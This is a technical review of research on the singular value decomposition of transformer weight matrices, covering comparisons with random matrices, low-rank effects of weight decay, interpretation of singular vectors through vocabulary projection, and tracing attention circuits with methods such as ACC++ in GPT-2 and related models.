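Dewage and colleagues conclude that value matrices are the least structured in models with grouped-query attention, where several query heads share one key head and one value head. But sharing also changes the shape of the key and value matrices, from 4,096 × 4,096 in Llama-2-7B to 1,024 × 4,096 in Llama-3-8B. In random matrices, this change alone would reduce the number of flagged values from about 1,290 to 140. The count for value matrices actually fell from 1,392 to 219, so most of the drop probably comes from the shape. In Llama-3-8B, the key matrices differ most from random matrices of the same shape, but the value matrices also clearly differ from them.

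The attention-output matrices of Llama-3-8B are also more concentrated than noise by this measure, although they have no clear outliers in the block that Staats and colleagues plotted. In Llama-2-7B, these matrices are closer to random. 34% of their singular values are above the threshold, and those values account for 79% of the squared norm.

A matrix with a nearly random spectrum can also have structure along particular coordinates, which singular values can't reveal because they don't depend on the choice of axes. In Llama-2-7B, Dewage and colleagues found that the attention-output weights that write to dimension 1512 of the residual stream are unusually large in all 32 layers.

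Effective rank can also vary with depth. In *Complexity-Guided Component-wise Initialization for Language Model Pretraining*, Garbers and Oh (2026) measured 11 models with the GPT-2 design, trained on several languages. They calculated effective rank by dividing each singular value by the sum of all of them, then taking the exponential of the entropy of the resulting shares, so a matrix with k equal nonzero singular values scores exactly k. This effective rank fell in the last few layers, most of all in the attention-output and MLP output matrices. The Frobenius norms of both types of matrix also grew almost linearly with depth. The attention-output matrices in the last layers of these models are therefore poorly described as near random.

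These studies don't show a consistent relationship between a layer's depth and how close its weight matrices are to low-rank. Staats and colleagues found many more large outlying singular values in the value matrix of Pythia's block 20 than in block 2's. But Dewage and colleagues found that the share of the squared norm above their threshold decreases from early to late layers, and the time-series study found that early layers are often easier to approximate with an SVD. The studies used different models and measures, so their results don't directly contradict one another.

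### Overlap with the activations

A deviation from the random prediction is stronger evidence of learning if the singular vectors also match directions in the data. To test this, Staats and colleagues ran each model on text and computed the covariance matrix of the activations that enter a given layer. Its eigenvectors fⱼ are the principal components of those activations. For each right singular vector vₖ of the layer's weight matrix, they define the overlap as

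Oₖ = maxⱼ |vₖ · fⱼ|

The formula uses the absolute value because the sign of a singular vector is arbitrary. An overlap of 1 means the singular vector coincides with a principal component. A random vector also has some overlap, typically about 0.12 in 768 dimensions and 0.06 in 4,096, because the formula takes the best match among many components.

In the MLP input matrix of BERT's block 10, which has 768 input dimensions, the overlap exceeded 0.5 in the outlier regions at both ends of the spectrum, meaning that more than a quarter of the vector's squared length lay along a single principal component. The overlap was much lower within the Marchenko–Pastur range. The large outliers of Llama's query matrix also had high overlap, while the attention-output matrix of Pythia's block 10 had almost none.

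One would expect training to produce this, because the gradient for a weight matrix is a sum of terms, each the product of an error signal and the transpose of an input. Training therefore changes how the matrix transforms the inputs it often receives, and its singular vectors turn toward those inputs.

The attention-output result has exceptions. In Pythia's block 15, the singular vectors with the largest singular values overlapped with the activations. In block 10, overlap appeared after 1,000 training steps and later faded, so a matrix that looks random at the end of training may have had structure earlier.

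The measure uses the best-matching principal component, regardless of how much the activations vary along it. A high overlap therefore shows that a singular vector matches some direction in the data, but not that this direction is important.

### Learning by shrinking a direction

The matches at the small end can also reflect learning. A small singular value means that the matrix nearly removes the input's component along the corresponding direction, and a network can learn to do this. For example, suppose that activations vary ten times as much along one direction as along the others, and that this variation doesn't help the layer. A singular value one tenth the size of the others reduces that direction's contribution to their level, and an even smaller one removes it almost entirely.

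Whether such learning shows up in the spectrum depends on the shape of the matrix. A random square matrix already has some singular values close to zero, so one more would not stand out. In a random matrix with four times as many rows as columns and a noise scale of 1, the singular values run from 0.5 to 1.5, so a value of 0.1 is clearly outside the random range. MLP matrices are often elongated like this, as are the key and value matrices of Llama-3.1-8B, which explains why small outliers appear in them.

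In the NeurIPS 2025 version of the paper, Staats and colleagues add a linear random-matrix model to explain how singular vectors with small singular values can carry more information than those with larger ones. They also report that removing singular values outside the range expected of a random matrix, including small ones, harms predictions far more than removing values within that range.

### How weight decay lowers the rank of attention products

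Training can also reduce the rank of a head's QK and OV matrices below the architecture's limit. *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers* (Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald, 2024) attributes this to weight decay. Applied to a single matrix, weight decay penalizes the sum of the squared singular values, which puts very little pressure on small ones. In an attention head, it acts on two factors, such as the query and key weights. This amounts to penalizing the nuclear norm of their product, the sum of its singular values.

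The reason is easier to see with numbers in place of matrices. Suppose two weights a and b have a positive product w, and weight decay adds a penalty of (a² + b²)/2. For a given w, the penalty is smallest when a = b = √w, where it equals w. Because this minimum penalty is linear in w rather than quadratic, its pull toward zero stays equally strong as w shrinks. If w does too little to improve predictions, weight decay shrinks it all the way to zero.

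For a matrix product W = ABᵀ, half the sum of the squared Frobenius norms of A and B is never less than the nuclear norm of W, and the two are equal when AᵀA = BᵀB. Training leads to this balance. Let G be the gradient of the ordinary loss with respect to W, and λ the strength of the penalty. At any point where training comes to rest, GB = −λA and GᵀA = −λB. Multiplying the first equation by Aᵀ and the second by Bᵀ gives

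AᵀGB = −λAᵀA and BᵀGᵀA = −λBᵀB

The left sides are transposes of each other and the right sides are symmetric, so AᵀA = BᵀB. Kobayashi and colleagues also prove that under idealized, continuous gradient descent, the gap between the two penalties shrinks exponentially, so the pressure toward low rank begins long before training converges.

Their analysis of a two-layer linear network shows how the penalty changes the singular values. Suppose the best unpenalized solution has singular values of 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, and λ is 0.4. With two factors, the penalty subtracts 0.4 from each value and stops at zero, leaving 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. With a single matrix, it divides every value by 1.4, so all five stay above zero.

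They then trained a language model with 125 million parameters and varied the weight decay on its attention layers. To measure rank, they calculated the fraction of singular values needed to reach 95% of their sum. Stronger decay lowered this fraction for both QK and OV matrices, and even the common setting of 0.1 reduced it noticeably compared with no decay. Perplexity changed little. With the MLP decay fixed at 0.1, it was 11.72 without attention decay, 11.67 at 0.1 and 11.70 at 0.25.

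Kobayashi and colleagues also checked the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and found that the two factors in each head were close to balanced. This suggests that weight decay acts much like a nuclear-norm penalty in that model, but it doesn't show how much rank weight decay removes. The theorem doesn't exactly cover Llama 2's QK matrices, because the model rotates queries and keys according to their positions before multiplying them.

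Heads that share inputs but not outputs could explain why value matrices have large outliers while attention-output matrices have few, despite the balance within each head. The spectra of these matrices combine all the heads of a layer. Suppose two heads read from the same direction and write to two perpendicular ones, each with strength 1. The combined value matrix then has singular values of 1.41 and 0, while the combined output matrix has two singular values of 1.

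In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) later found a weaker effect at the default weight decay of 0.1. In their 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 models, both the QK and OV matrices stayed close to full rank at that setting, as they are in the finished OLMo-2-1B model. A decay of 1.0 roughly halved the rank of the QK matrices but left the OV matrices close to full rank. In their Llama-2 models, the rank of the OV matrices barely changed up to a decay of 1.0, but above that, both rank and performance collapsed. The two studies used different models, data and training lengths, so it's unclear why the default setting had a visible effect in only one of them.

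Han and colleagues also found that models learned new tasks better during fine-tuning if they had been trained with more weight decay than the default. They conjecture that lower-rank QK matrices help by keeping the model from fitting noise in its training data. But stronger decay also reduced overfitting and made information in the activations easier to extract with a linear classifier. Since they didn't vary rank separately, we can't tell from their experiments how much of the benefit comes from lower rank.

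## Do singular vectors correspond to concepts when they are translated into words?

The overlap between singular vectors and activations shows that training shapes these vectors, but it doesn't show what they mean. One way to find out is to translate each vector into a list of words. Beren Millidge and Sid Black did this for the language model GPT-2 in *The Singular Value Decompositions of Transformer Weight Matrices Are Highly Interpretable* (2022), and found that most of the strongest singular vectors in its later layers translate into words with a recognizable theme. Later studies have extended the method to other models, but only some of them tested whether a vector has the effect its words suggest.

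### From a vector to a list of words

The unembedding normally scores tokens from the final residual-stream vector, but one can also apply it to a direction from the middle of the network. This assumes that it works as a decoder throughout the model, a premise that *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, states explicitly. For singular vectors, the procedure has four steps:

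1. Compute the SVD of a head's OV matrix or of an MLP's input or output matrix.
2. Take the singular vectors on a side that faces the residual stream.
3. Multiply each one by the unembedding, which gives a score for every token.
4. List the tokens with the highest scores, and separately those with the lowest.

For example, suppose the residual stream has two dimensions and the vocabulary has four tokens. The unembedding has the rows (0.9, 0.1) for "fire," (0.8, 0.3) for "flame," (−0.8, 0.2) for "ice" and (0.1, 1.0) for "the." The direction (1, 0) gives these tokens scores of 0.9, 0.8, −0.8 and 0.1, so "fire" and "flame" are at one end of the direction and "ice" is at the other.

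Both ends matter because the sign of a singular vector is arbitrary, and a head can write toward either end depending on its input.

An attention head's OV matrix both reads from and writes to the residual stream, whereas an MLP matrix does only one of these. The OV matrix's input singular vectors show what the head reads and its output singular vectors show what it writes, so a word list for a head is ambiguous unless the analyst says which set it comes from.

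### Themes in GPT-2

Millidge and Black mainly studied GPT-2 medium, which has 24 blocks (layers) with 16 attention heads each. In head 10 of block 22, the second singular vector translates into words about writing, the third and fourth into words about recordings, and the seventh into words about social media, especially Twitter. Many heads have a broad theme like this, with each vector covering one aspect of it. Others have no such theme. For example, head 3 of the same block has separate vectors for cold, rain and animals, among other things, and a direction with fire at one end and ice at the other. Millidge and Black suggest that such opposites can share a direction because they rarely need to be active together.

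The first singular vector is usually an exception. It tends to have the most common tokens at one end and the rarest at the other, so it reflects token frequency more than any topic. Image classifiers have no vocabulary to translate into, but *The SVD of Convolutional Weights* (2022) used singular vectors to interpret them. Brown, who worked on that project, reported that the first singular vector was systematically less interpretable there too. In the classifier VGG-16, it often represented a fur or hair texture common to many classes.

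MLP matrices cover a wider range of topics than single attention heads, and their vectors stay readable further down the spectrum. But in GPT-2 medium, their word lists no longer have clear themes by around the 100th vector. In early layers, readable vectors more often concern grammar or spelling, such as adverbs ending in "-ly" or fragments of words.

### Counting the readable vectors

Millidge and Black estimate that 70% to 80% of the top 50 singular vectors in the later blocks are interpretable. To measure this more carefully, they labeled the 40 strongest directions of every MLP input matrix in GPT-2 medium by hand, 960 in total, which took about six hours. They accepted a direction if roughly 70% to 80% of its listed tokens shared a theme, and rejected it if the list clearly mixed several themes. The share they accepted rose almost steadily from early to late blocks.

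These judgments are subjective, and Millidge and Black describe their own labels as noisy and debatable. They therefore also had GPT-3, a larger language model, label the top 30 directions of the MLP matrices in the small, medium and large versions of GPT-2. They first prompted GPT-3 for a theme, then prompted it to check whether the theme fit the words. They counted a direction as interpretable only if it passed both steps. The share of interpretable directions rose from about 40–50% in early blocks to 80–90% in later ones, which agrees with the trend in the hand labels.

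Hand ratings and GPT-3 ratings differed on which singular vectors are readable. In the hand ratings, the first vector was usually unreadable, the middle ones were the most readable, and later ones were less so. GPT-3 rated about 70–80% of vectors as readable at every position up to the 30th. Millidge and Black call this a major inconsistency.

Millidge and Black's prompts may explain part of it. The first prompt gave GPT-3 an example list containing "the," "and," "a" and punctuation marks, with "prepositions" as the correct answer. The human labelers rejected such lists of very common tokens when they appeared in the first singular vector. An example in the second prompt accepted "verbs" as the theme of a list that included "hopeless" and "darkest." Millidge and Black also found that GPT-3 tended to invent themes for meaningless lists, and the second prompt only partly corrected this.

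As a control, the same translation was applied to random Gaussian matrices and gave lists with no visible themes, so the unembedding doesn't produce a theme from just any direction. But these lists were checked by eye. Running them through the GPT-3 labeler as well would have shown how often it assigns a theme to noise.

Even a perfectly labeled theme, such as newspapers, might show only that a layer's weights reflect which words occur together, not that the layer does anything specific with the concept. A reader of the original post compared the results to latent semantic analysis, an older technique for searching documents. It counts how often each word appears in each document, adjusts the counts so that very common words matter less, and takes the SVD of the resulting table. After a further rotation, this also gives readable themes, although no neural network is involved. The random-matrix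 control can't distinguish the two explanations, because random matrices contain no information about which words occur together. A stricter control would use random combinations of the directions along which the activations vary most.

Another way to test a label is to check whether it predicts the model's behavior on new text. Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) did this for MLP neurons, without using the SVD, in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*. Their method computes the kurtosis of a direction's token scores, which is high when a few scores lie far from the rest. It then rotates a neuron's weights toward directions with high kurtosis while keeping them close to the original.

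A language model described each resulting direction from its top tokens and text that matched it. It then wrote new examples that fit the description and others that didn't. A description passed if the neuron responded significantly more strongly to the examples that fit. Depending on the model and layer, 46% to 71% of descriptions passed, compared with 17% to 25% for a random baseline. The same test could be used on singular vectors, though these figures don't apply to them.

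### Deleting a direction

If a singular vector represents fire, removing it should make the model less likely to output "fire." Millidge and Black tested this by subtracting one term from an OV matrix, replacing W with W − σuvᵀ. They gave the model a prompt that strongly suggested the word "fire" and deleted the fire direction from head 3 of block 22. The log-probability of "fire" fell much more than when they deleted the head's other directions. It rose when they deleted the direction they had labeled "ice." Deleting a term removes both ends of its direction, so the fire and ice deletions must have removed different terms, even though fire and ice also appear as opposite ends of one direction in this head.

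This is causal evidence that the labels mean something, but it comes from one head and one word. Millidge and Black also found that deleting a vector from one head or MLP rarely changed the model's overall behavior. They attribute this to redundancy, since many layers seem to do similar work. A small effect is therefore weak evidence against a label, because other layers may make up for the deletion.

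Millidge and Black's search for concepts points to another limitation. They used the model's token embeddings to turn a set of words into a query vector, then looked for singular vectors with a similar direction. When the words were a singular vector's own top tokens, the cosine similarity between the query and that vector was only about 0.5, which means the query's direction accounted for about a quarter of the vector's squared length. Millidge and Black aren't sure why the match is so poor, and some of the loss may come from the embedding step. Still, a short word list could leave out most of what a singular vector contains.

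Later work on GPT-2 has tested directions more systematically. Ahmad and colleagues found directions tied to "he" and "she" and changed the model's predictions by scaling them. *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers*, a 2026 conference paper, splits MLP weights into pairs of directions, one that detects an input pattern and one that affects the output. It scores each pair by its direct causal contribution to the model's predictions.

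### Early layers and QK matrices

In GPT-2 medium, singular vectors are less readable in earlier blocks, and most are unreadable in roughly the first five. Either these vectors have no clear function, or the unembedding translates them poorly. The unembedding converts the network's final hidden state into predictions, but an early layer's output still has to pass through many other layers before that step.

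In *Finding Usable Weight Mechanisms with Tiled SVD*, Manvi and Tajreen (2026) provide evidence for the second explanation. They added output directions to the residual stream of Gemma-2-2B, a 26-layer Google model, and measured how the score of each possible next token changed. They compared those changes with the scores from the unembedding, using a rank correlation that is 1 if both put the tokens in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated.

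| Layers (numbered from 0) | MLP output | Attention output |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | −0.03 to 0.07 | 0.00 to 0.53 |
| 9–12 | 0.15 to 0.54 | 0.53 to 0.55 |
| 18–24 | 0.35 to 0.69 | 0.33 to 0.49 |
| 25 (last) | 0.91 | 0.75 |

In the early MLP layers, a direction's word list is almost useless for predicting its effect on the output. The direction might still have a definite function that appears only after later layers process it. The high values in the last layer are less impressive than they look, since little computation remains between that layer and the unembedding. Manvi and Tajreen decomposed blocks of columns separately, so the exact numbers may differ for singular vectors of whole matrices.

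Translation also works poorly for QK matrices, even in later layers. Millidge and Black suggest that this is because QK matrices handle syntax more than meaning. For example, some heads attend to a token that followed an earlier copy of the current one, whatever that token is. These heads use the relationship between positions in the text, which a list of words can't describe well.

### Concepts in the attention heads of CLIP

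A vocabulary of single tokens also covers only a limited set of concepts. *From Weights to Concepts* (Gentile, Dall'Asen et al., 2026) uses a richer vocabulary of phrases from ConceptNet, a large database of everyday concepts, to interpret CLIP, a type of model that maps images and text into the same space. It projects the output singular vectors of the OV matrices in the last four layers of CLIP's image encoder into this shared space and compares each vector with the text embeddings of the phrases.

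Choosing only the phrases closest to a vector gives coherent lists but misses much of the vector's content. For example, a vector for a red apple might be matched only to "apple," which leaves out the color. Gentile and colleagues instead express each vector as a weighted sum of a few phrases. They start with the closest phrase, then repeatedly add one that matches the part of the vector not yet explained, favoring phrases similar to those already chosen. One vector was expressed as a mixture of "winterwear," "barren trees in winter" and similar phrases. Another combined "two girls," "comedy duos" and "two credit cards," which suggests it represents pairs of things.

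Gentile and colleagues had GPT-5-mini rate the coherence of each explanation from 1 to 5. This score partly measures the algorithm, because the bonus favors related phrases whether or not the vector is coherent. Their other check, of how much of the vector each explanation captures, is therefore important. When they replaced the singular vectors of the last layer with versions rebuilt from the phrases, accuracy on several image classification tests hardly changed. They call the method data-free, though it uses the average embedding of a large image collection to correct for an offset between images and text.

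Gentile and colleagues also tested the labels by editing the model. The Waterbirds dataset shows birds against backgrounds that don't match their natural habitats, which misleads classifiers that rely on the background. They used a language model to pick out the singular vectors whose phrases were about backgrounds, then set the corresponding singular values to zero. The table compares this with deleting the same number of singular values at random and with removing whole heads chosen by TextSpan, an earlier method. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the hardest combination of bird and background.

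| Edit | Overall accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.5% | 47.9% |
| Random singular values | 72.0% | 45.1% |
| Whole heads (TextSpan) | 81.8% | 68.0% |
| Singular vectors about backgrounds | 82.7% | 70.6% |

This is much stronger evidence than the fire example, because the labels alone determined which directions to delete and the random control lowered accuracy. However, removing whole heads gives most of the same gain, so choosing individual vectors adds only a little here.

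Other edits had smaller effects. Rescaling singular values according to their relevance to a task raised accuracy by 0.3 to 1.0 percentage points on three datasets. Suppressing directions related to nudity and violence barely increased how often the model retrieved safe images in response to unsafe text, from 29.3% to 29.5%. A model trained specifically for this reached 46.3%.

### Heads that recall facts and heads that copy

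In language models, researchers have also used word lists to explain heads they had already found by other means. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (Campregher, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied prompts that state a falsehood, such as that Australia's official language is Indonesian, and then ask the model to complete the same statement. The model can either copy the false answer or recall the true one. The paper identified heads in Pythia-6.9B that favor each response and translated the singular vectors of those heads' OV matrices into words.

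Some lists matched what the heads do. Head 18 in layer 20 promotes true answers about locations and languages, and its words are about these topics. Head 17 in layer 15 promotes copying on any topic, and its words mostly concern basic grammar, as one might expect. But head 7 in layer 21 mainly matters for answers about organizations, while its words are about food, clothing and hobbies. The lists can therefore suggest what a head does, but they don't reliably predict when it matters.

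Campregher and colleagues also report that Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) used this method on a smaller Pythia model. The heads that Yu and colleagues had identified using questions about capital cities were strongly related to geography and generalized poorly to questions on other subjects.

The 2025 study intervened on whole heads. In GPT-2, for instance, multiplying two heads' attention to the false answer by 10 raised the number of true answers from 412 to 5,274 out of 10,000. This shows that the heads affect the answer, but it doesn't test the individual singular vectors, which Campregher and colleagues only translated into words.

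### Reading the unembedding itself

The output singular vectors of the unembedding matrix need no translation because each already has one entry per token. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (Miyashita, 2026) lists the top 20 tokens for each of the 30 strongest singular directions in three models. The score in the table is the average cosine similarity between the unembedding rows of the tokens in a list, so a higher score means the model represents those tokens more similarly.

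| Model | Average score | Some of the themes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.14 | Common words and punctuation, software terms, numbers |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.39 | Old English spellings, French adjectives, adverbs such as "obviously" |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.25 | Korean characters, with many lists mixing languages and topics |

A high score doesn't necessarily indicate a concept. Qwen's highest-scoring lists consist of Korean characters that share a script but not a meaning. The rows of tokens that rank highest on the same direction also share a component along that direction by construction. If all tokens share a strong component, even randomly chosen ones will look similar, so the scores need to be compared with those of random lists.

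Miyashita was surprised to find that the top tokens for Gemma's strongest direction are words printed with the "long s," a letter form that fell out of use around 1800, and infers that the model's training data contained a lot of historical text. Word frequency could also explain this result. In GPT-2, the first singular vector often separates common tokens from rare ones, and words with a long s are presumably rare. Miyashita's code lists only the highest-scoring tokens, so the vector's arbitrary sign determines which end of the direction is shown. Looking at the tokens at the other end would help distinguish the two explanations.

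Miyashita read these directions but did not intervene on them, and so did not test the paper's suggestion that changing a few of Gemma's strongest directions could control its choice of words. The paper also reports that several of Qwen's directions contain vocabulary too offensive to print, and recommends checking for such lists before releasing a model. The lists show which tokens would become more likely if the final residual-stream vector pointed in a given direction. How often the vector points that way depends on the rest of the network and on the prompt.

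## Can singular directions be used to trace how a model computes an answer?

Researchers use circuit tracing to try to show whether a model uses a particular direction to answer a given prompt. A word list only suggests what a singular vector might mean. A circuit is the set of attention heads and MLPs that together produce an answer, along with the signals that pass between them. Researchers now use the singular vectors of QK matrices to find those signals, even though these vectors translate poorly into words.

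### The attention score as a sum of channels

Let x be the residual-stream vector of the token that attends, and y the vector of a token it could attend to. A head's score for this pair is xᵀΩy, where Ω is its QK matrix. Replacing Ω with its SVD turns the score into a sum:

xᵀΩy = σ₁(x·u₁)(v₁·y) + σ₂(x·u₂)(v₂·y) + …

The attention score of a head with 64 dimensions is a sum of 64 terms. Each term multiplies a singular value of the QK matrix by two components from the residual stream, the attending token's along u and the other token's along v, so it is large only if both components are sizable. For example, suppose a head has two terms, with singular values 4 and 1. If the attending token x has components 0.5 and 2 along the u directions and the other token y has components 3 and 0.5 along the v directions, the terms are 4 × 0.5 × 3 = 6 and 1 × 2 × 0.5 = 1, so the score is 7.

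Each term can be split further, because x is the sum of everything that earlier components wrote to that token. If one earlier head wrote 0.4 of the 0.5 in this example, it accounts for 4.8 of the 7 points. An earlier component can therefore influence the head's attention by writing along u or v, which makes each term a candidate channel between them. Anything written to the attending token at a right angle to all 64 u directions has no effect on the score.

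This is one of many exact sums of 64 terms. Rotating the 64 u directions within the subspace they span, and adjusting the other side to match, gives another. The SVD is special because its directions are orthogonal on both sides, but that doesn't show that the model uses them as channels. Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026) note in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* that several studies assumed a match between singular vectors and features without a sound justification. A convincing test of a tracing method would compare singular directions with another basis of the same size.

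### A task with a known circuit

Most of these studies use the same task, indirect-object identification. The model has to complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary." Kevin Wang and colleagues introduced the task in 2022 and identified the main attention heads that GPT-2 small uses to perform it. The model has 12 layers with 12 heads each.

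Duplicate-token heads detect that "John" has appeared before. Inhibition heads use this signal to make mover heads attend less to "John." The mover heads then attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output. Researchers label heads by layer and number, counting from zero, so 9.9 is a mover head in layer 9. Because these roles are known, the task is useful for checking new methods, but success on it is only weak evidence that a method will work when the circuit is unknown.

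### Finding channels in the weights

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, began this line of work by looking for links between attention heads using only the weights. They started with Elhage and colleagues' composition score, which divides the Frobenius norm of the product of two heads' matrices by the product of the matrices' norms. For whole matrices, the score was too noisy to be useful, because pairs of heads known to interact didn't reliably score higher than random pairs.

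Splitting each earlier head's OV matrix into its singular terms and scoring each term separately made the links between heads much clearer. For a single term that writes along direction u, the score for its effect on the later head's attending token simplifies to ‖Ωᵀu‖ / ‖Ω‖. The term's singular value cancels out, so the score measures only how strongly the later head reads u. A random direction in 768 dimensions scores about 0.036. In inhibition head 8.6, one term's score with mover head 9.9 was five standard deviations above the average for 8.6's terms. The other inhibition heads also had a dominant term, and two terms linked duplicate-token head 3.0 to inhibition heads.

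Merullo and colleagues tested whether the model uses these channels. They deleted one dominant term at a time and measured how much more the mover head attended to "Mary" than to the first "John." Deleting a term generally reduced this difference by 7% to 14%, although deleting the one in head 7.3 had little effect. They also replaced an inhibition head's output with a scaled copy of the channel's direction. The scale determined whether the mover head attended less to the first or the second name, whatever the names were, so the channel carries a name's position rather than its identity. Random heads and other terms didn't have this effect.

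These controls show that the chosen terms are special among singular terms, but not that singular vectors are the best basis. The closest comparison is with a direction that other researchers had found by optimizing for the task. Swapping the channel's signal between two prompts removed 97.5% of the model's preference for the correct name and made it choose the other name 35% of the time, compared with 111.5% and 45.1% for the optimized direction. The two interventions weren't quite equal in size, since Merullo and colleagues swapped directions in several heads and the optimized baseline was a single vector. Still, the directions taken from the weights came fairly close to matching the optimized one.

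They also used the channels to explain why GPT-2 small struggles with a task in which it sees a list of objects, then the same list reordered with one missing, and has to name the missing object. Setting the channels of three inhibition heads to values chosen for the correct object's position raised accuracy from 64% to 86% with three objects, and to about 51% with eight, roughly the unmodified model's level with four. The intervention requires knowing the answer's position, so it provides evidence about what the channels control but isn't a practical way to improve the model.

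The method didn't find a low-rank channel between previous-token heads and induction heads, a well-known pair that helps models continue repeated text. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira, 2026) found this link by ignoring singular values and comparing the whole 64-dimensional subspaces that two heads write to and read from. Its score is the sum of the squared cosines of the angles between the subspaces, which is 64 for identical subspaces and averages about 5.3 for random ones in 768 dimensions.

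This measure reproduced the known links in GPT-2 small more clearly than the composition score of whole matrices did. But only one of its strongest links from one head's output to another's value weights connected two heads with known roles, even though Merullo and colleagues had found a clear two-term channel of that type. Some links may therefore be spread over many directions while others use one or two. If so, neither method would find them all.

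### From fixed channels to individual prompts

Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, found that the relevant singular vectors depend on the input, so weights alone can't identify them. They ran GPT-2 small on 256 indirect-object prompts and examined cases in which a head put more than half its attention on one token. They split each attention score into 64 terms, one for each pair of singular vectors of the head's query-key matrix, and discarded the largest set of terms whose sum was zero or less. Usually 20 or fewer terms remained, and often only 2 or 3.

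The rule tends to keep few terms because it cancels positive terms against negative ones, so the small counts are weaker evidence that heads use few channels than they appear to be. With 64 independent random terms of equal variance, it would keep about 4 if their total were one standard deviation above zero, and about 15 if it were three standard deviations above. The counts would be more informative if compared with counts from a rotated basis.

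### Tracing a circuit with ACC++

The same research group later developed a method called attention-causal communication (ACC). Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, improved it and named the new version ACC++. It traces a circuit from one run of the model on one prompt. For a head that attends strongly to a particular token, it does the following:

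1. Split the attending token's vector into the outputs of all earlier components, which are the token embedding, attention heads and MLPs.
2. Project each output onto each u direction of the head's QK matrix. Every combination of a component and a direction is a candidate signal.
3. Estimate how much each candidate contributes to the head's attention to the chosen token.
4. Remove candidates in order, starting with the highest estimate, until the attention falls below a threshold. The removed candidates are the signals.

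A head in layer 9 of GPT-2 small has 118 earlier components and 64 directions, which gives about 7,500 candidate pairs. ACC++ repeats the procedure for the attended side with the v directions, but removes each candidate from every token the head could attend to, because those tokens compete for attention.

This competition comes from softmax, the function that converts scores into attention weights that add up to 1. Suppose a head can attend to tokens A and B, and three candidates add (3, 0), (2, 2) and (0, 1) to their scores. The total is (5, 3), which gives A 88% of the attention. Removing the second candidate lowers A's score by 2 but leaves its attention at 88%, because B's score also falls by 2. Removing the first candidate instead cuts A's attention to 27%.

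ACC++ handles this with integrated gradients, an attribution method that gradually raises all the scores from zero to their actual values and adds up each candidate's effect on the attention weight as they rise. A candidate that adds the same amount to every token's score gets an attribution of zero. The older ACC used a linear approximation of attention, which added unnecessary components to the circuit.

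The threshold is k divided by the number of tokens the head can attend to, with k between 1.5 and 2.5. A lower k produces larger circuits. For 15 tokens and k = 2.5, the threshold is 17%, while evenly spread attention would give each token 7%. Franco and colleagues chose this range of k because it separates ordinary attention weights from unusually large ones in their data, and they call the choice a heuristic.

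To build a full circuit, ACC++ starts with components that directly affect the answer's score and finds the signals that cause them to attend where they do. It then repeats this for the heads that sent those signals, working backward until there is nothing left to trace. When a signal comes from an MLP, the trace doesn't explain what caused the MLP to produce it.

### One matrix for every distance

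Many models, including Llama 2, Pythia and Gemma, use rotary position encoding, which rotates queries and keys by position. A head in these models therefore has a different effective QK matrix for each distance between tokens. Merullo and colleagues couldn't apply their query and key scores to such models, and ACC needed a separate matrix for each distance.

ACC++ moves the rotation into the token vectors. Let W be the query matrix, R the rotation at the token's position, and W⁺ the pseudoinverse of W, for which W⁺W is the identity. Replacing the token vector xᵀ with xᵀWRW⁺ before multiplying by W gives xᵀWR, which is the rotated query. The same works for keys, so each head needs only one SVD. Biases become constant vectors added to the token vectors. The method requires query and key matrices that have full rank and aren't nearly rank-deficient, which Franco and colleagues checked for the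 models they studied.

The resulting scores are exact, but the method still requires choosing a basis. The fixed matrix is the one the head applies at distance zero, when a token attends to itself. At other distances, the effective matrix generally has different singular vectors, so decomposing it would give different candidates.

### How small and how readable are the circuits?

The table shows average circuit sizes on the indirect-object task. Nodes are model components and edges are signals between them. The last column gives the share of ACC++ signals that passed an interpretability test.

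| Model | Nodes, ACC → ACC++ | Edges, ACC → ACC++ | Interpretable signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 205 → 85 | 639 → 154 | 63% |
| Pythia-160M | 123 → 76 | 354 → 147 | 50% |
| Gemma-2 2B | 688 → 87 | 7,086 → 215 | 31% |

The smaller circuits match reference circuits from earlier work about as well as ACC's do, so the reduction doesn't seem to have removed much that the reference circuits contain. Most signals use only one singular direction, but the method favors this result because it builds its candidates from single directions and stops as soon as attention is low enough.

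To test whether the signals were interpretable, Franco and colleagues collected the token pairs that activated each signal most strongly in a large text dataset. One language model described the signal from these examples, and a judge model checked whether the description fit them better than random examples. They counted a signal as interpretable if the difference was statistically significant after correcting for the large number of tests. This standard is fairly easy to meet, and random directions may sometimes meet it too, as the random baseline did in a similar test by Avrahamy and colleagues.

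The readable signals showed a difference that lists of components would miss. In GPT-2 small, mover head 9.9 receives different signals depending on the order of the names. When the correct name comes second, as in "Jack and Kelly … Jack gave a basketball to," four heads write a feature to "Kelly" that marks it as the second item in a pair. Head 8.6 writes the same feature to the final token, and 9.9 attends to "Kelly" because the two match. This fits the earlier finding that inhibition heads pass on information about position. When the correct name comes first, the signals represent more general parallel structure. Pythia's circuits vary more with the wording of the prompt than with the order of the names.

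### What the removal test establishes

Removing the selected signals from the head's input, while leaving the rest unchanged, lowers the head's attention below the threshold. This is direct causal evidence that the signals affect the head's attention. It doesn't show that these signals alone would keep the attention at its original level, or that no other set could be removed with the same effect.

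The test also doesn't show what a head writes once it attends, or how much the signals matter for the final answer. A head's attention can change without affecting the prediction, for instance if another head copies the same name. Franco and colleagues therefore also removed or strengthened signals while the model performed the indirect-object task. This often changed performance substantially, whereas changing random signals had much weaker effects. The interventions barely changed the residual stream as a whole (cosine similarity of about 0.99), so general disruption is unlikely to explain the effect.

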